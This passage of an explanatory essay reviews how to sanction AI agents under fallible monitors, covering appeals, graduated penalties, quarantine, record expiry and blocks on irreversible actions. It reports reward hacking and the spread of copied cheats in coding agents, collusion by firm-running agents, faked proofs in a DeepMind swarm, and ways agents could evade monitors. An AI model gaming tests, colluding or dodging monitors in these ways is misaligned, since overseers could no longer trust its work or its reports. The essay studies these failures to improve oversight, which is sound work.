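The shortest suspension is the same in both cases, so the appeal does little to weaken deterrence. Accusations that survive an appeal are also more likely to be correct. When 1% of actions are defections, 15% of the monitor's accusations are correct before appeals and 45% of the remaining ones are correct afterwards.

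This benefit depends on the appeal overturning false accusations more often than true ones. An appeal that overturned half of each would be a form of random forgiveness. At b = 1.5, suspensions would then have to last seven rounds, and honest agents would spend 15% of their time suspended, slightly more than with no appeal. Sending the same log back to the same model could easily have this result, so an appeal should bring in new evidence, such as the recipient's own files. For disputed entries in a shared knowledge base, Johnson proposes excluding the original reviewers, which would help if the new reviewers did not tend to miss the same things.

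A refundable deposit could discourage guilty agents from appealing. At b = 3, avoiding a one-round suspension is worth about 1.9. With a deposit of 0.5, returned if the appeal succeeds, on average an innocent agent gains about 1.4 by appealing and a guilty one loses about 0.26.

Agents that accept blame too readily may never appeal. If innocent agents confessed 41% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in CAVE-BENCH, the appeal process would overturn 47% of false accusations instead of 80%. An operator could avoid this by reviewing every suspension automatically, at least where the stakes justify the expense. If a review takes longer than a one-round suspension, an innocent agent will have served the suspension before being cleared, and only compensation can make up for the loss.

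### Graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources, and one of her principles for lasting institutions is that sanctions should start small and grow with repeated offences. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies this principle to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a counter for each player's defections. Penalties rise with the counter, which can fall over time so that a first mistake does not raise penalties forever.

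In *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated 90 agents fighting through 60 levels of increasingly strong enemies. Agents that broke an agreement to fight or defend could lose access to weapons, shields and potions for some number of levels. Short exclusions let free-riders waste equipment, but long ones left the group too poorly armed to survive. When the length was fixed, groups did best with exclusions of four levels, and exclusions of seven or more were about as bad as none.

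When exclusions were graduated, growing by one level with each repeat offence, groups did well even if the maximum was long, because agents rarely reached it. But at the best length, fixed and graduated exclusions worked equally well. The simulation, which included no false accusations, supports graduated sanctions mainly as protection against choosing too long a penalty.

When the monitor makes mistakes, a warning weakens deterrence against the first offence, so the next penalty has to be harsher. Suppose that in the running example the first accusation brings only a warning, which has a 10% chance of lapsing after each good verdict. A second accusation before the warning lapses brings suspension, after which the agent starts with a clean record. The suspension has to last four rounds to deter an agent with no warning on its record from defecting.

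| Share of time suspended | One round after every accusation | Warning first, then four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary honest agent | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Honest agent misread half the time | 33% | 49% |
| Constant defector | 47% | 64% |

Escalation contains constant defectors better, but it barely helps ordinary honest agents and makes things worse for unusual honest ones. Like the counting rules described earlier, it treats repeated accusations as stronger evidence, which fails when the monitor keeps making the same mistake. A warning is more useful if somebody investigates before the next step.

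*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with language models. Pairs of agents ran competing firms that sold two products, and could raise their profits by each taking over one product. Software checked for this division of the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower penalties by competing again.

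| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 44% |
| Graduated sanctions | 5.6% |

Each condition had 90 runs. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It blocked another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

The main comparison tested the whole package, so it does not isolate the effect of escalation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also judged success by the same two measures that the software used to trigger penalties, market concentration and specialisation. Agents may have learned to keep both measures low while colluding in other ways, a risk the paper acknowledges. It does not measure wrongful sanctions.

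Its condition for deterrence also leaves out false accusations. It requires only that the chance of a sanction times its severity be at least the gain from colluding. But an honest agent risks sanctions too, so deterrence depends on how much colluding raises that risk. In the running example, accounting for this raises the minimum severity from 1.11 to the 1.18 seen earlier, or to 2.50 for the agent that the monitor misreads half the time.

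Language models may not respond to every kind of sanction. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulated a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. The option to punish had raised final contributions by about 12 tokens in the original experiment with people, but it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in the simulations. The market experiment may have turned out differently because its firms saw a notice every round with their status, the penalties and how to recover. Johnson makes the related point that agents with no memory between sessions can't learn from a warning unless the system keeps showing it to them.

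### Letting records expire

If accusations never expire, honest agents accumulate false ones for as long as they stay. At a false accusation rate of 5% per round, 74% of honest agents have at least four after 100 rounds. If accusations expire after 20 rounds, only 1.6% have four or more at any given time. A rule that punishes agents on their fourth accusation should therefore let old accusations expire, or it will eventually punish nearly everyone.

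Letting accusations expire also helps cheats, which can wait for old accusations to disappear before defecting again. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm, and no experiment described here has measured that for AI agents.

In Johnson's protocol, an inactive agent's good and bad marks fade at the same rate, so waiting does not change its score but makes later verdicts count for more. Suppose an agent has 6 good marks and 14 bad ones, a score of 30%. At the rate used in Johnson's simulation, both numbers halve after about 70 inactive rounds. Ten good verdicts would then raise the score to about 65%, compared with 53% if the old marks had not faded.

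A general amnesty is a cruder form of expiry. In one version of Blackledge and colleagues' simulation, a newly elected leader cancelled the previous leader's exclusions. This greatly reduced the damage from overly long exclusions, because agents often served only part of them.

### Quarantine

Faults and deliberate defections need different responses, even when they produce the same accusations. Johnson proposes quarantining faulty agents. A quarantined agent has less influence, and its work goes into a low-priority review queue, but the quarantine does not count as a step towards expulsion. Its operator can report and repair the fault. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply.

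The protocol distinguishes faults from attacks by the pattern of errors. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favour bad contributions or oppose good ones suggest hostile intent. This could fail for an honest but unusual agent, whose accusations are not random. A hostile agent could also add random mistakes to look broken.

Johnson states that the chance of wrongly imposing a serious sanction is bounded, but gives only an informal argument and derives no number. Johnson argues in part that a wide window of 50 rounds makes passing errors unlikely to trigger escalation, but for a fixed number of allowed violations, a wider window makes escalation more likely because it holds more errors. An honest agent in the running example can expect 2.5 false accusations in 50 rounds.

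The simulation doesn't resolve this either, because no agent committed enough violations to trigger even the first sanction, and removing sanctions changed none of the results. Yet the paper reports that 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or broken agents wrongly received serious sanctions in its two scenarios. These figures are hard to reconcile with the absence of sanctions, so they can't be used as evidence that quarantine protects honest agents.

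### Published reasons

An agent needs to know what it is accused of before it can appeal, repair a fault or accept a penalty without retaliating. The gossip experiments suggest that other agents need the reason too, since cooperation dropped without written messages.

Johnson's protocol requires reviewers to attach a reason from a fixed list, such as "inaccurate" or "unsourced". If the group often withdraws entries that reviewers approved as well sourced, the operator can see that judgements about sourcing keep failing. Accusations could carry reasons too. If appeals often overturned accusations made for the same reason, that would point to a specific defect in the monitor.

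Publishing exact thresholds is riskier because an agent can stay just below them. An operator could tell an agent which action triggered an accusation and what evidence supports it without revealing the threshold.

### Checking trusted partners less often

Checking takes time and money, and each check of an honest agent risks a false accusation. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, modelled a strategy that starts as tit-for-tat and checks its partner less often after a few cooperative rounds. In most of their calculations, it then checked with 25% probability each round and otherwise cooperated without checking. If it caught the partner defecting, it returned to tit-for-tat permanently.

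A strategy that checks its partner's moves in only some rounds does not retaliate for accidental defections in the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, making this strategy available raised cooperation most when 2% to 3% of moves went wrong, and it still helped at error rates of up to 10%. Cooperation rose even though the population could also adopt a strategy that cooperated until it was trusted and then always defected. In the same game, checking 4% of the time produced less cooperation than checking 25% of the time.

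The errors in this model are mistaken moves, and each check reveals the move correctly. If the monitor is fallible, checking a quarter of rounds has the same effect on incentives as overlooking 75% of accusations. That exceeds the 59% limit on forgiveness in the running example. The operator can make up for this with longer suspensions, and three rounds are enough. An honest agent then spends 3.6% of its time suspended, compared with 4.8% when the operator checks every round and suspends for one round. This works only if the agent cannot predict which rounds the operator will check.

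Trust should also affect how an operator interprets an accusation. If a trusted partner defects in only one round in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the monitor's accusations against it are correct. Perret and colleagues' strategy never restores lost trust, so one false accusation would permanently end the arrangement. They suggest that letting agents rebuild trust could support more cooperation but also attract more exploiters.

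### When cheating spreads

A serious objection to this leniency is that agents may copy any cheating that goes unpunished. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

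When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An automatic check had accepted the cheats, so these were missed defections that appeared in the record as approved work.

Rejecting cheats deterred later cheating much less than one might expect. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 workers that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated. Some of them might have cheated without seeing it, but the experiment had no group with an empty record to test this. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

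A rejected cheat still shows other agents a working way to pass the test. Suppose k agents see each defection, the monitor misses 10% of defections, and agents copy 94% of the accepted cheats they see and 34% of the rejected ones. Each defection then leads to about 0.4k more, so cheating grows if at least three agents see each one. If the system hid every cheat it caught, each defection would lead to about 0.094k more, and cheating would grow only if at least 11 agents saw each one. These are rough upper estimates because they treat all later cheating as copying. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

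Warnings worked better, particularly early on. After an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% did when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first exposure if honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

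The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread in a research swarm. One agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The swarm soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

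These findings show that missed defections do more harm than the donation game suggests, which is a reason to accept more false accusations where agents can see and copy one another's work. They support severe punishment less strongly, because Vaid did not test whether penalising the copiers would have stopped them. Every warning in the experiments was true, so the results do not show how much honest work false warnings would disrupt. Agents also differ in how they respond to seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw this happen.

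Delaying approval would address the spread without punishing anyone. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team first. For the weather-data agents, a transfer would stay marked "unconfirmed" until the recipient has checked the file.

### When one accusation is enough

Some harms leave no time to gather more evidence. If an agent is about to delete the only copy of a database, waiting for a fourth accusation is pointless. Let q be the probability that the accusation is true, H the harm from letting a bad action through and K the cost of blocking a good one. Blocking is worthwhile if

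qH > (1 − q)K.

When 1% of actions are defections, q is about 15% in the running example, so a block is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 5.5 times the harm done by blocking an honest action. Pausing a deletion for an hour easily meets that condition if the data could not be recovered. Pausing a delivery of weather readings probably does not, because the sender can deliver them again or pay for the loss.

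A block can therefore be right even when the agent is probably innocent. Operators should not record it as a defection, count it towards escalation or let it change how others treat the agent. Otherwise, honest agents that handle dangerous tasks would collect bad records because operators block those tasks more readily. A block also needs a deadline for review, since an indefinite block is effectively a suspension.

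Johnson's protocol lets any agent file an urgent report about illegal content, leaked personal data or other immediate harms. A designated reviewer quickly decides whether the report is credible. If it is, the system hides the entry but keeps its status unchanged until a full review restores or removes the entry. A reporter loses more reputation for an unfounded urgent report than for an ordinary failed dispute, because agents could otherwise use temporary blocks to harm rivals.

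Results from CAVE-BENCH also support blocking irreversible actions. In its experiments, a gate on destructive commands prevented most of the damage that falsely accused agents did to their own work.

### Proposals for governing groups of agents

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 ICML workshop, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should test models together with the rules that govern them. They say that agent societies do not simply need more punishment, and that institutions should make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. Short suspensions, published reasons and appeals all fit these aims. The paper proposes experiments that vary the models, tasks, shared resources, enforcement and ways of repairing cooperation, but it reports no results. It therefore leaves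 open how much deterrence is lost by making sanctions reversible, and whether agents behave differently under rules they could regard as legitimate.

The August 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid and colleagues advises organisations to work out who governs the agents in a system, decide whether to deploy there, choose controls to match and recognise the limits of their own power to act. For sanctions, this means a company can set suspensions and appeals for its own agents, while companies sharing a marketplace have to agree on them in advance. In an open environment, there may be nobody to hear an appeal. The report is a framework based on existing work. It explicitly makes no policy recommendations and does not test sanction rules. It lists multi-agent evaluation and standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

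Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes running the missing tests by placing matched populations of agents under different institutions and comparing the outcomes. To test sanction rules this way, researchers would need to include accusations they know to be false, so that they could count wrongful sanctions as well as deterred defections.
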